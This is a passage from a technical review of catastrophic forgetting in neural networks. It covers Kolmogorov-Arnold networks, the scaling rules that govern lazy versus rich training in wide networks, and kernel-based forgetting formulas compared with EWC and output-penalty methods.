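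*KAN* (2024), which introduced the design, also suggested that it could avoid catastrophic forgetting. In the test, a KAN and an MLP were trained to fit a curve with five bell-shaped peaks, using the data around one peak at a time. The KAN changed its curve only where the current data lay and ended with all five peaks, while the MLP reshaped its whole curve at each stage and lost the earlier peaks. The paper attributed this difference to locality, but called the example extremely simple and questioned whether the result would hold in many dimensions, where "locality" is hard to define.

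Lee, Gomes and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Still Catastrophically Forget but Differently from MLP* and pointed out that the network has no hidden layer. It is a single fine-grained spline from input to output, so the test is essentially the hat example with smoother bumps, and the KAN's success follows from the kernel.

Larger KANs lose this protection because their units add up curves from many inputs, which causes the interference between points with shared coordinates. Hidden layers increase the interference, because two distant inputs can reach the same part of a later spline, and training the earlier layers changes which part each input reaches. Lee and colleagues call such collisions "spline input overlap" and note that overlap is often desirable, since a network can reuse a feature such as a line in an image only if old and new tasks use the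 same part of a spline.

Practical KANs also multiply each connection's curve by a trainable scale. Changing the scale to correct one point changes the curve everywhere, so the scale acts like the shared weight v in the one-unit linear network. For a pure spline the scale is redundant, so freezing it works here too.

Lee and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on three sequences of regression tasks. They measured backward transfer in R², the share of variation in the targets that the predictions explain.

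| Tasks | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| 34 physics equations | −0.120 | −0.213 |
| Wind power, 8 quarters of a year | −0.067 | −0.134 |
| River height and rain, 7 periods | −0.400 | −0.283 |

The KAN forgot more in two of the three. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because it was narrower. A KAN connection needs several coefficients where an MLP connection needs one, so a KAN with the same number of parameters has fewer units. When they added a penalty on changing weights important to earlier tasks, the KANs usually did better than MLPs with the same penalty. On the physics equations, average R² was 0.998 for the KAN and 0.907 for the MLP.

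### Measuring the overlap

In November 2025, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tried to turn overlap into a bound on forgetting. They define the *support* of a connection for a task as the set of inputs on which its curve is nonzero. If no connection's supports for task i and a later task overlap, the later task cannot change the parameters that task i uses, and forgetting is zero. Otherwise, for a later task j,

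F_i ≤ C · Σ_ℓ N_ℓ · L_ℓ · Δ_ij.

Here F_i is the rise in task i's loss since the network learned it, and Δ_ij is the longest overlap on any connection. N_ℓ is the number of curves in layer ℓ that feed from one input, L_ℓ bounds their steepness, and C depends on the loss. The argument is that a curve of limited steepness cannot move far if it changes only on a short interval. The proof then adds up the layers' changes as if later layers never amplified them, but steep curves could. If the supports are random intervals of lengths s_i and s_j within a range of length 1, the expected overlap is s_i·s_j, so tasks with wider supports interfere more.

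Another theorem by Rahman and colleagues bounds the expected overlap between two tasks by a constant times r^(d_i + d_j), where r is the radius of a support and d_i and d_j are the tasks' dimensions. They conclude that forgetting grows exponentially with dimension, but for small r the bound shrinks as dimension grows. With r = 0.1, r^(d_i + d_j) is 0.01 for two one-dimensional tasks and 10⁻¹⁰ for two five-dimensional ones. Coordinates shared by chance, as in the additive model, are a better reason to expect forgetting in high dimensions.

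In their first experiments, a network learned five addition tasks in turn, adding 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5 to the digits 1 to 9. When the numbers were in binary and the network processed two bits and a carry at a time, forgetting stayed below one millionth. But the first task contains seven of the eight possible combinations of two bits and a carry, and training on it lowered the loss on all the other tasks. The network therefore retained earlier tasks largely because the tasks share a rule, rather than because they have separate supports.

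With decimal digits, the KANs forgot: after the second task, the loss on the first had risen by 0.46 with 10 grid cells and by 0.32 with 20. After all five tasks, the rises were 0.68 and 0.57. Rahman and colleagues report that forgetting divided by overlap is nearly constant, between 0.72 and 0.77 for the coarser grid and between 0.61 and 0.64 for the finer one. This is weak evidence for a straight-line relationship between the two, because the overlaps only ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. The ratio also changes with the grid.

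The image experiments compared a transformer containing KAN layers with an MLP version that also had a penalty against forgetting. After two CIFAR-10 tasks with up to 8 images each, the smallest KAN version kept 100 per cent accuracy on the first task, while the MLP version fell to about 80 per cent. On the harder Tiny ImageNet photographs, the MLP version forgot less.

Finally, they edited facts in two Llama 2 language models through small KAN or MLP adapters, with the same penalty for both. After five tasks, the KAN adapters kept higher accuracy in 9 of the 16 combinations of model, data set and number of edits with narrow adapters, and in 13 of the 16 with adapters twice as wide. But the KAN adapters had about ten times as many trainable parameters as the MLP adapters, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of coordinates.

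Cheon (2026), in *KAN-CL*, measured the kernel itself. In Cheon's formula, each spline coefficient contributes the product of its bump's heights at the two inputs, multiplied by the slopes of the later layers, so it contributes nothing if the inputs lie under different bumps. Cheon compared a KAN classifier on top of a convolutional network with an MLP classifier of the same size. The part of the kernel that links different tasks, scaled by the kernels within each task, was only 6 to 18 per cent smaller for the KAN.

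The grid helps explain why the difference is so small. It has five cells and uses cubic splines, so every input value activates four of the eight bumps. Two values share no bumps only if one lies in the first cell and the other in the last, which accounts for 2 of the 25 ordered pairs of cells. Cheon's full method cuts forgetting by 88 and 93 per cent on two image benchmarks relative to a baseline with only the KAN classifier, but it also includes penalties that keep important coefficients and the convolutional network near their old values.

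### When a spline classifier forgets more

In *KAC*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct practical test of the early claim. They replaced only the final linear classifier with a KAN layer in three recent methods for learning image classes in sequence. On 20 successive tasks from ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, accuracy did not improve and in some cases fell. When they tested the two parts of the KAN layer separately, the B-splines caused a severe drop in accuracy in all three methods.

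Their explanation is that a single spline layer fits high-dimensional data poorly, so training on a new task has to make larger changes to the features that feed the classifier, which disrupts the features of old tasks. In terms of the kernel, a classifier with little overlap of its own can still increase the overlap that comes from the rest of the network. Hu and colleagues did not isolate this mechanism, but it is consistent with the damage coming from the local part.

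Another version used Gaussian bumps instead of B-splines. On 40 tasks, it raised the final accuracy of L2P, a method that steers a pretrained image model with small learned inputs, from 66.0 per cent with the linear classifier to 69.7 per cent. On five tasks, it made no difference. Gaussian bumps never fall exactly to zero, so strictly separate supports cannot have caused the improvement.

### The same network in both coordinates

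None of these comparisons between KANs and ordinary networks isolates the effect of the parametrization. Actor, Southworth and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs*, show that an ordinary ReLU layer, with its activation placed before its weights, allows one corner per input, while a KAN layer allows a grid of them. With the same number of hidden units, the ordinary network represents fewer functions, though a larger one can represent all of the KAN's functions. Swapping hats for ramps changes only the coordinates, but swapping a KAN for an ordinary network also changes the model class, as happened with Toussaint's competing units.

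Actor and colleagues also changed the parametrization while keeping the model class fixed. They trained the same KAN, with the same corners, once with spline coefficients and once with ramp coefficients. One task was a surface with creases, and the other was a smoothed version of XOR, in which the output's sign depends on whether two conditions agree.

| Task and number of coefficients | Mean squared error, ramps | Mean squared error, splines |
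|---|---|---|
| Creased surface, 55 | 0.011 | 0.0017 |
| Creased surface, 230 | 1.35 | 0.0025 |
| Smoothed XOR, 250 | 0.0021 | 0.00014 |
| Smoothed XOR, 1,300 | 1.46 | 0.028 |

The larger networks trained for fewer passes to equalize computation, which puts the results in both of their columns at a disadvantage. Random starting weights may also have given the two systems different starting functions, so the path of training may not explain the whole gap. The errors measure how well each network fits a single task and don't measure forgetting.

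Another run started with the coarse grid and refined it in stages. Every curve on a coarse grid is also a curve on the finer one, so refining the grid does not change the function. On the creased surface, this lowered the spline network's error to 0.00004 but left the ramp network's at 0.011, no better than the coarse grid alone. Southworth and colleagues attribute the ramp network's result to its learning smooth patterns first, so that training on the finer grid still works mainly on patterns the coarse network has already fitted.

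## Wide networks under two scaling rules

Hats and ramps describe the same curves with different parameters. Multiplying a layer's output by a constant is a smaller change of coordinates, but in wide networks it can determine whether the hidden layers learn anything. The *width* N of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer, or the number of channels in a convolutional network.

### Dividing the output by a constant

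Take a network with one input, one output and N hidden units,

f(x) = (1/(γ√N)) · Σ v_i·φ(u_i·x),

where φ is the activation function and the weights u_i and v_i start as random numbers of typical size 1. The constant γ has no effect on the model class, because multiplying every v_i by γ cancels it. But it divides the tangent kernel K by γ². To keep the output learning at the same speed, we multiply the learning rate by γ², which makes it η0γ². A step on input x with error e then works as follows.

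1. The slope of the output with respect to u_i is v_i·φ′(u_i·x)·x/(γ√N), where φ′ is the slope of φ.
2. u_i moves by this slope times e times the learning rate, which is η0·e·v_i·φ′(u_i·x)·x·γ/√N.
3. That movement changes the output by η0·e·(v_i·φ′(u_i·x)·x)²/N. All N contributions have the sign of e, so they add up to an amount that depends on neither γ nor, on average, N.

The output weights v_i move by amounts of the same order. So γ sets how far each hidden unit moves as the network learns, about γ/√N, but doesn't change how fast the output starts to learn.

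The *neural tangent parametrization* keeps γ = 1 at every width. The *maximal update parametrization* lets γ grow as γ0√N, where γ0 is a constant. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, vary γ0 to move from lazy training (near 0) to rich training (at 1). The first four rows of the table give their definitions, and the other rows follow from the steps above.

| | Neural tangent rule | Maximal update rule |
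|---|---|---|
| Factor on each hidden layer's output | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Extra division of the final output, γ | 1 | γ0√N |
| Learning rate | η0 | η0γ0²N |
| Variance of the starting weights | 1 | 1 |
| Movement of a hidden unit in one step | about 1/√N | about γ0 |
| Size of the output before training | about 1 | about 1/(γ0√N) |
| Change in the output in one step | about 1 | about 1 |

Under the neural tangent rule, widening a network from 64 units to 4,096 cuts each unit's movement to an eighth. The network still learns, because the small movements of its many units all change the output in the same direction. In the limit of infinite width, the features don't move at all, K keeps its starting value, and training is lazy. Under the maximal update rule, each unit moves about as far in a wide network as in a narrow one.

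Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every rule that scales the layer factors, starting weights and learning rate by powers of N. They proved that if nothing diverges and training changes the function, the infinitely wide network either learns features or trains with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers tanh units and a smooth approximation to ReLU, and it assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with the width. They also showed that pretraining does not help transfer in the fixed-kernel limit. If we replace the last layer, a pretrained network does no better than a random one, even if we fine-tune all of it.

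### The same run described two ways

We can remove the constant γ without changing what the network computes by dividing the last layer's initial weights by γ. Under plain gradient descent, training also stays the same if the last layer learns at rate η0 and all earlier layers learn at rate η0γ². We can therefore describe the maximal update rule either as a change of coordinates or as a different starting point with learning rates that depend on the layer.

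Yang and Hu list a family of such equivalences, in which changes to a layer's factor, starting weights and learning rate cancel exactly. In this literature, "parametrization" means all three together. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, call the term "somewhat misleading" for this reason. The comparisons below hold the model class fixed at each width, but they show the combined effect of all three, not the effect of the map from parameters to functions alone.

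### Width and the dial on Split-CIFAR10

Graldi and colleagues trained six-layer *residual networks* with a base width of 64. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input. Their main benchmark, Split-CIFAR10, divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and the network has a separate output layer for each task. They trained on each task for five epochs using SGD without momentum or weight decay. They tuned η0 once, on all the data together at the base width.

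They measured forgetting as a relative drop in accuracy. A network that falls from 100 to 80 per cent has forgotten 20 per cent, and one that falls from 40 to 30 has forgotten 25 per cent, although it lost fewer points.

Forgetting fell as the networks got wider under the neural tangent rule, but not under the maximal update rule with γ0 = 1, where the curves for the wider networks almost coincided. A two-layer network showed the same contrast on Permuted-MNIST, where each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of the digit images.

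They then varied γ0 at several widths. When the network trained on all the classes together, more feature learning and more width both lowered the error. Sequential training gave a different picture:

- Below a threshold, the features hardly changed from task to task, forgetting was low, and extra width lowered it further.
- Above the threshold, feature change and forgetting both rose sharply, and extra width no longer helped.
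- The final average error was lowest at γ0 ≈ 0.1, at every width tested.

As γ0 rose towards 0.1, the network learned each new task much better and forgot only slightly more. Above 0.1, further increases improved learning on new tasks less and less and caused much more forgetting. Since the best γ0 carries over from small networks to large ones, one could tune it on a small network and use it on a large one. It also carried over to deeper networks under a version of the rule that corrects for depth. A network without skip connections behaved much like the residual network.

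These two experiments overlap. The rules coincide at width 64 with γ0 = 1, so at width N the maximal update rule divides the output by γ0√(N/64). The neural tangent rule at width N is therefore the maximal update rule with γ0 = √(64/N). Widening a network from 64 to 4,096 under the neural tangent rule lowers the equivalent γ0 from 1 to 0.125, close to the best setting. For the same reason, the value 0.1 is meaningful only relative to the base width.

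The one-hidden-layer network suggests why width helps only below the threshold. Give two tasks separate output weights v_i and v′_i. For an input a from the first task and b from the second, the kernel entry that links them (with γ = 1) is

K(a,b) = (1/N) · Σ v_i·v′_i·φ′(u_i·a)·φ′(u_i·b)·ab.

Because v_i and v′_i start out independent, the terms have random signs and their sum is only about 1/√N, so a wide enough network hardly forgets if its weights barely move. When the weights do move, training on each task pushes that task's output weights towards the features it uses. Where the two tasks use the same features, v_i and v′_i become correlated, which adds a term of order γ0² that remains at any width. The calculation doesn't explain the Permuted-MNIST result, since all the tasks there share one output layer.

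### When the tasks are alike

On Permuted-MNIST, Graldi and colleagues varied the similarity of the tasks by leaving some of the pixels unscrambled. The more similar the tasks, the less the features changed at any given γ0. The threshold moved to higher values, and so did the best setting, which reached 1 when the tasks were identical. (A sentence in the paper's introduction has the direction reversed.)

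They also split the Tiny ImageNet photographs into tasks with between 2 and 40 classes, because they expected tasks with more classes to overlap more. With 2 classes per task, the results resembled those on Split-CIFAR10. With 40, forgetting first rose and then fell as γ0 increased, and γ0 = 1 gave the lowest average error. The network's features changed a lot during the first task but hardly at all during later ones, so the first task acted as pretraining. Greater width also reduced forgetting in this setting. But a task with 40 classes has twenty times as many images as one with 2, so the first task may have produced reusable features simply because it was larger.

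Task similarity also has more than one component. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, analyzed very wide networks whose tasks share an output layer. In a simplified version of their theory, forgetting after two tasks is twice the difference between two measures of similarity. The first is how far the tasks rely on the same features, and the second is how far they apply the same rule to those features. A second task causes the most forgetting when it applies a new rule to the old features, and little when it keeps the old rule or uses different features. Scrambling pixels changes both measures together, so the Permuted-MNIST results don't separate their effects.

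### Do wider networks forget less?

Before 2025, researchers disagreed on whether width helps. Mirzadeh and colleagues, training for five epochs per task, found that it clearly did. The last column below is average forgetting divided by accuracy right after learning, a rough measure of relative forgetting.

| Network and benchmark | Width | Forgetting, points | Accuracy right after learning | Relative forgetting |
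|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, rotated digits | 32 | 36.9 | 95.5 | 39% |
| Same | 2,048 | 26.7 | 96.6 | 28% |
| Wide residual network, Split-CIFAR100 | 1× | 37.3 | 81.1 | 46% |
| Same | 8× | 29.4 | 87.5 | 34% |

They suggested that wide networks train lazily and that the gradients of different tasks become closer to perpendicular as width grows. According to Graldi and colleagues, a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues found that scale helps pretrained models but not models trained from scratch.

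Wenger and colleagues repeated the comparison on wide residual networks, training for either 5 or 50 epochs per task. Wider networks forgot less with 5 epochs, but not with 50. They argued that the short runs had left the wider networks undertrained, with less accuracy to lose. That may be true of their own runs, where peak accuracy fell with width, but it doesn't fit the table above, where accuracy right after learning rose with width. The learning rate may explain the difference, because Wenger and colleagues used the same one at every width, while Mirzadeh and colleagues picked the best settings for each network.

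Graldi and colleagues propose that all three results depend on how much the features move. In their account, the default settings of PyTorch, the software library most researchers use, amount to the neural tangent rule, so the wider networks in the first study were lazier. With longer training, the features have time to move even in wide networks, which removes the benefit of width. Pretrained networks already have useful features and barely change them later, so width helps them again, as in the 40-class experiment.

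In a direct test of training time on Split-CIFAR10 under the neural tangent rule, longer training changed the features more, increased forgetting and reduced the advantage of width. This is compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem, which applies only when the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows.

The claim about PyTorch's default settings is less secure. Those settings fix the starting weights but leave the learning rate to the user. According to Yang and Hu, a network with these settings trains lazily if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and its outputs blow up if the rate is larger. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, show that the effect of larger rates depends on the loss function. With squared error, they do break training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers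 and language models, a rate proportional to 1/√N lets the outputs grow without bound, but the loss and gradients stay stable and the hidden layers keep learning features at every width. The best learning rates they found in practice, including for GPT-style language models, often fell about this slowly as width grew.

So a standard network need not become lazier as it widens if its learning rate is retuned at each width, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did retune it. Wenger and colleagues found that the weights of their fully trained residual networks still moved far from their starting values at the largest widths. Graldi and colleagues have shown that laziness can produce the benefit of width, but not that it did so in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study.

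Depth raises the same issue. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that extra layers didn't reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it. Graldi and colleagues attribute this to depth increasing feature learning under both rules. With the depth-corrected rule, forgetting stayed roughly constant as depth increased. Shan and colleagues predict that depth reduces forgetting when tasks share an output layer, but their prediction applies to a limit where the hidden weights hardly change.

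### What else the dial changes

Raising γ0 from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the learning rate by 100. This keeps the initial speed of the output constant, but it may not suit the rest of training. In concurrent work, Atanasov and colleagues found that scaling the learning rate with γ0² is best for lazy networks but too steep for rich ones. Graldi and colleagues cite this result and acknowledge that an oversized learning rate could have caused the sharp rise in feature change at the threshold, but they leave the question for later. Joint training kept improving up to γ0 = 1, so the rate was not high enough to spoil ordinary learning. It could still have added to the forgetting, and retuning η0 at each value of γ0 would test this.

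Changing γ0 also changes the network's initial function. At a given width, the untrained output is 100 times larger at γ0 = 0.01 than at γ0 = 1, and the network has to undo that random output before it can fit anything. Graldi and colleagues avoided this in the two-layer network by starting the last layer at zero. Forgetting still rose once γ0 passed a threshold, and the best γ0 was again about 0.1, so the initial output can't be the whole explanation. They don't describe doing this for the residual networks.

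Their measure of forgetting, the relative drop in accuracy, can also mislead on two-class tasks, where guessing scores 50 per cent. A network that learns a task to 60 per cent and falls back to 50 has lost everything it learned, but its relative drop is only 17 per cent. One that falls from 95 to 70 has a larger relative drop, 26 per cent, but keeps almost half of what it learned. Very lazy networks learn each task poorly, so the measure understates how much of that learning they forget. The final average error is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this flaw, and it is also lowest at an intermediate γ0.

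The infinite-width theory supports the result on a much smaller scale. Graldi and colleagues derived equations for an infinitely wide two-layer network that learns features over several tasks, applying the one-step formula with a kernel that changes as the features do. Solving the equations takes time proportional to the cube of both the number of examples and the number of tasks, so they used only 30 MNIST images, three per digit, and two tasks. The second task scrambled all the pixels. They compared training losses instead of accuracy on new images, and the finite networks approached the predicted curves as they got wider. Above the threshold, wider networks even forgot slightly more. The match with the predicted curves confirms the equations for the two-layer network, but the evidence for residual networks remains purely experimental.

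Two networks that both learn features can still forget differently. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept training in the rich regime and varied only the starting weights. An imbalance between the first and last layers, or more varied output weights, encouraged individual units to specialize. Specialized networks forgot most when tasks were of intermediate similarity, while forgetting in the others changed monotonically with similarity. The effect of task similarity that Graldi and colleagues report may therefore depend on their starting weights as well as on γ0.

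### Fine-tuned transformers

Graldi and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Some evidence on transformers comes from work on lazy networks. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves bounds on forgetting in lazy two-layer networks, including the role of width, and finds some of the predicted behaviour in small transformers on artificial data.

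*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the link between features and forgetting in language models, though it varies neither the width nor the scaling rule. Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions. But when a missing expansion appeared in the input, the models still represented it like its synonyms and used it correctly to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

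A model can therefore lose a behaviour while its features stay almost fixed, so we can't fully equate forgetting with feature learning. The early loss is what a fixed kernel would produce when new data conflict with old answers. The later loss comes from noise in the updates, which slowly moves the features. The time until the behaviour disappears grows as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, but the time until the features decay grows as 1/η², so a lower learning rate can produce the same change in behaviour with less damage to the features. Weight decay made the later loss happen sooner, and a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it.

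## A trainable last layer on frozen features

Forgetting is easiest to calculate when the features cannot move at all. A common way to adapt a large pretrained network is to freeze everything except its last layer. The frozen part, or *backbone*, turns each input x into a fixed list of numbers φ(x), its features, and training changes only the weights w in the output w·φ(x). The Jacobian row for x is then φ(x) itself, and K(a,b) is the dot product φ(a)·φ(b), which stays the same throughout training. (A network in lazy training behaves almost the same way, with its starting gradients as the features.)

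### From new errors to old answers

The forgetting formula from the start of the report, Δf(A) = −K(A,B) · (K(B,B) + λI)⁻¹ · r(B), is exact for this model. Ido Hidekel and Dan Raviv derive it in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*. Let δ be the change in the weights during task B, and let J_A and J_B list the features of the old and new inputs.

1. After the change, the errors on task B are r(B) + J_B·δ. The loss is half the sum of their squares plus (λ/2)|δ|², an optional penalty for moving away from the old weights.
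2. At the minimum the slope is zero, so (J_BᵀJ_B + λI)·δ = −J_Bᵀ·r(B).
3. A standard matrix identity turns this into δ = −J_Bᵀ·(K(B,B) + λI)⁻¹·r(B). The matrix to invert now has one row per new output instead of one per weight.
4. The old outputs change by J_A·δ. Since J_A·J_Bᵀ is K(A,B), this gives the formula.

When λ = 0, many values of δ may fit the new data. Gradient descent then converges to the shortest one, as in the line example. A pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse when the inverse does not exist.

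The factor r(B) is the old model's error on the new data. If it is zero, nothing changes. The inverse converts these errors into a coefficient for each new example, accounting for the effect that new examples have on one another's outputs. For instance, two new examples with identical features and targets each need only half the coefficient that one would need alone. K(A,B) then converts the coefficients into changes in the old outputs. All three factors can be computed before training on B.

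Most of this was already in the literature. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, gave a formula for the change in the output at any input x after each task in a series. Setting x to the old inputs gives the formula above. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, applied the result to forgetting by splitting K(A,B) into the strengths of the main feature directions in each task and the cosines of the angles between those directions. They also pointed out that a later task can cancel the drift an earlier one caused. Their upper bound on forgetting grows with the cosines, but as printed it is guaranteed to hold only for a single later task, because drifts in the same direction add up before they are squared. Hidekel and Raviv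 acknowledge that their derivation isn't new, but they add an analysis of which old outputs move.

### Separating two overlapping examples

Suppose the old input has features (1, 0.5) and the new one has features (0.5, 1). The kernel entry between them is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the new input's entry with itself is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. To raise the new output by 1, training moves the weights by (0.4, 0.8), which also raises the old output by 1/1.25 = 0.8. Setting λ = 1.25 pulls all the weights equally towards their old values, and the new output then rises by 0.5 and the old one by 0.4. Learning and forgetting are therefore both halved here.

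Now replace the features φ1 and φ2 with

z1 = (4/3)φ1 − (2/3)φ2 and z2 = (4/3)φ2 − (2/3)φ1.

The old input becomes (1, 0) and the new one (0, 1). This change of coordinates is invertible, so the model represents exactly the same functions as before and can start from the same one. But training on the new input now changes only the weight on z2, which leaves the old output unchanged. In the original coordinates, this is a weight change of (−2/3, 4/3), which also raises the new output by 1. Gradient descent in those coordinates didn't produce it because it is a longer step than (0.4, 0.8).

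The separation is a disadvantage when the old answer also needs to rise. If it needed to rise by 1, the update would make four-fifths of that correction in the original coordinates and none of it in the new ones. The update's effect on unseen inputs also differs. For example, the output for an input with features (1, 0) rises by 0.4 in the original coordinates and falls by about 0.67 in the new ones.

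With two features, at most two examples can be perpendicular to each other. A third example with features (1.5, 1.5) always has an output equal to the sum of the other two, so no choice of coordinates lets us correct its output without changing at least one of theirs. This limit comes from the model class rather than the parametrization. Examples within one task may overlap, so separating whole tasks requires only that the tasks use independent sets of feature directions.

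*Orthogonal gradient descent* provides similar protection without new features. It removes the part of each update that would change the outputs on stored old examples. In the example, it also ends at (−2/3, 4/3). Bennani and colleagues prove that when K is fixed, it leaves the outputs on all stored examples unchanged.

### Predicted and actual drift

Hidekel and Raviv compared the predicted changes with the real ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of changes point in the same direction. They trained a last layer on Split-CIFAR-100, which divides 100 image classes into tasks. The similarity was 0.994 with a frozen ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and within 0.0001 of 1 with two frozen vision transformers. They attribute the ResNet's lower similarity to incomplete training. The formula is approximate for small networks trained from scratch on Split-CIFAR10 and on Split-MNIST,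 which divides the ten digits into five tasks, but the similarity exceeded 0.99 there too.

Cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of the changes. The overall magnitude of K(A,B) serves as a rough forecast of that size. Its rank correlation with actual forgetting was 0.88 across pairs of Split-MNIST tasks, but only 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

The one to six directions that carry 50 to 90 per cent of the drift are eigenvectors of K(A,A), the patterns in which the old outputs tend to move together. A few such patterns dominate K(A,A) whatever the new task is, so K(A,A) alone could have concentrated the drift. To test this, Hidekel and Raviv ran a control on Split-MNIST that kept the kernels and replaced the new task's errors, r(B), with random errors of the same total size. About four directions out of 500 held 90 per cent of the real drift's energy (squared length), compared with 217 for the drift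 from random errors. The new task's errors therefore produce most of the concentration, probably because they are so alike. Every new image needs higher scores for new classes and lower scores for old ones.

### Penalties on weights and penalties on outputs

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) protects old tasks by making some weights harder to change than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). During the new task, it adds to the loss

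(λ/2) · Σ_i F_i·(w_i − old w_i)²,

where F_i, the *Fisher information* of weight i, is the average squared slope of the log probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight. EWC remains a standard baseline, although van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, warns that the usual way of computing F_i is a crude approximation.

The values F_i are the diagonal of a larger Fisher matrix, whose other entries describe how changes in two weights combine. For a linear output with squared error, the full matrix would give the penalty (λ/2)(δ1 + 0.5δ2)² in the two-feature example, which is λ/2 times the squared change in the old output. EWC keeps only the diagonal, so its penalty is (λ/2)(δ1² + 0.25δ2²). This correctly treats the first weight as more important, but it penalizes a rise in one weight even when a fall in the other would cancel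 its effect. With this penalty, the old output rises by 0.59 for each unit of rise in the new one, instead of 0.8. Increasing λ shrinks both changes without altering that ratio.

If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the old features, the old input becomes (1.118, 0) and the new input becomes (0.894, 0.671). A rotation doesn't change K, so plain training still moves the old output by 0.8. But the Fisher matrix is now exactly diagonal. EWC holds the first weight in place, so only the second weight changes and the old output stays the same.

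| Rise in the old output per unit of rise in the new one | Original coordinates | Rotated | Separating (z1, z2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on the old output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the old output itself is zero in every column because it depends only on what the model computes. The coordinates still affect how quickly gradient descent reduces the penalty, and which solution training finds if more than one fits the stored examples.

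Limiting changes to the old outputs also limits forgetting in a more general setting. In *PLATE*, Cosentino (2026) considers a set of allowed updates in which an update of length 1 changes the old outputs by at most ε, to first order. A small update of length ρ from this set raises the old loss by at most an amount proportional to ρ²ε². Under an extra assumption about the curvature of the loss, some allowed update causes a rise of that order, so updates that are only roughly perpendicular to the old features can still cause forgetting.

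*Distillation* penalizes any change from the outputs the model gave before the new task. The *spectral penalty* of Hidekel and Raviv applies only to the component of that change along the top k eigenvectors of K(A,A). Since K(A,A) depends on the parametrization, the parametrization affects which changes the spectral penalty covers.

They compared the methods on five tasks with one output layer shared by all ten classes. The table gives final accuracy and the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, both in per cent.

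| Method | Split-MNIST accuracy | Split-MNIST forgetting | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7 | 99.6 | 17.5 | 85.8 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 99.5 | 18.7 | 88.7 |
| Replay of stored examples | 56.7 | 53.3 | 21.5 | 82.7 |
| Distillation | 80.3 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 77.4 |
| Spectral penalty | 77.9 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

The network forgot least with the spectral penalty, but partly because it learned less. Assuming the forgetting figures are averages over the four earlier tasks, accuracy on a digit task just after training on it was about 99 per cent with distillation and about 87 per cent with the spectral penalty. On CIFAR-10 it was about 91 and 73 per cent. Both output penalties also used stored examples from old tasks, which EWC did not, but storage alone can't explain their lead, since replay used stored examples too. The number of stored examples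 does affect which output penalty is better. With 20 stored examples on Split-MNIST, a spectral penalty on 50 directions reached 71.8 per cent accuracy and distillation 67.1, but with 200 examples the spectral penalty reached 88.3 and distillation 92.4.

A network trained with EWC on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9 classified only 1.3 per cent of the old digits correctly, but got 84.4 per cent right when the choice was restricted to the old classes. It could still tell the old digits apart, but the scores for the new classes had risen above all the old ones. EWC had roughly halved the drift both inside and outside the vulnerable directions, much as a larger λ does in the two-feature example. With a separate output layer for each task, EWC reached 88.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and forgot 1.2 points, while distillation reached 89.2 per cent and forgot 4.6 points.

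Shared outputs are a known weakness of EWC. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) restricts its tests to settings where the task is known, citing a 2019 study that found EWC performs poorly when it isn't. But EWC can still help with shared outputs. Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018), in *Rotate your Networks*, also split the ten digits into two halves with a shared output layer, and plain EWC kept 85.8 per cent accuracy on the half learned first, against 6.1 per cent without it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, adapted a pretrained vision transformer to ten CIFAR-100 tasks without telling it which task an image came from. A form of EWC raised final accuracy from 83.0 to 87.9 per cent. These studies used different networks and settings from Hidekel and Raviv's, and none of them tests which difference matters.

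The results on a frozen backbone, where the theory is exact, are also hard to interpret. On ten Split-CIFAR-100 tasks, both output penalties ended near 40 per cent accuracy. EWC ended near 10, as did gradient projection memory, which keeps updates perpendicular to the strongest old feature directions. Hidekel and Raviv take this as evidence that parameter-based protection solves the wrong problem. But in a linear model, an update perpendicular to all the old features cannot change any old output, so the projection method must have protected too few directions or left too few for learning the new tasks. The average accuracy doesn't show which.

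### Rotating the weights before protecting them

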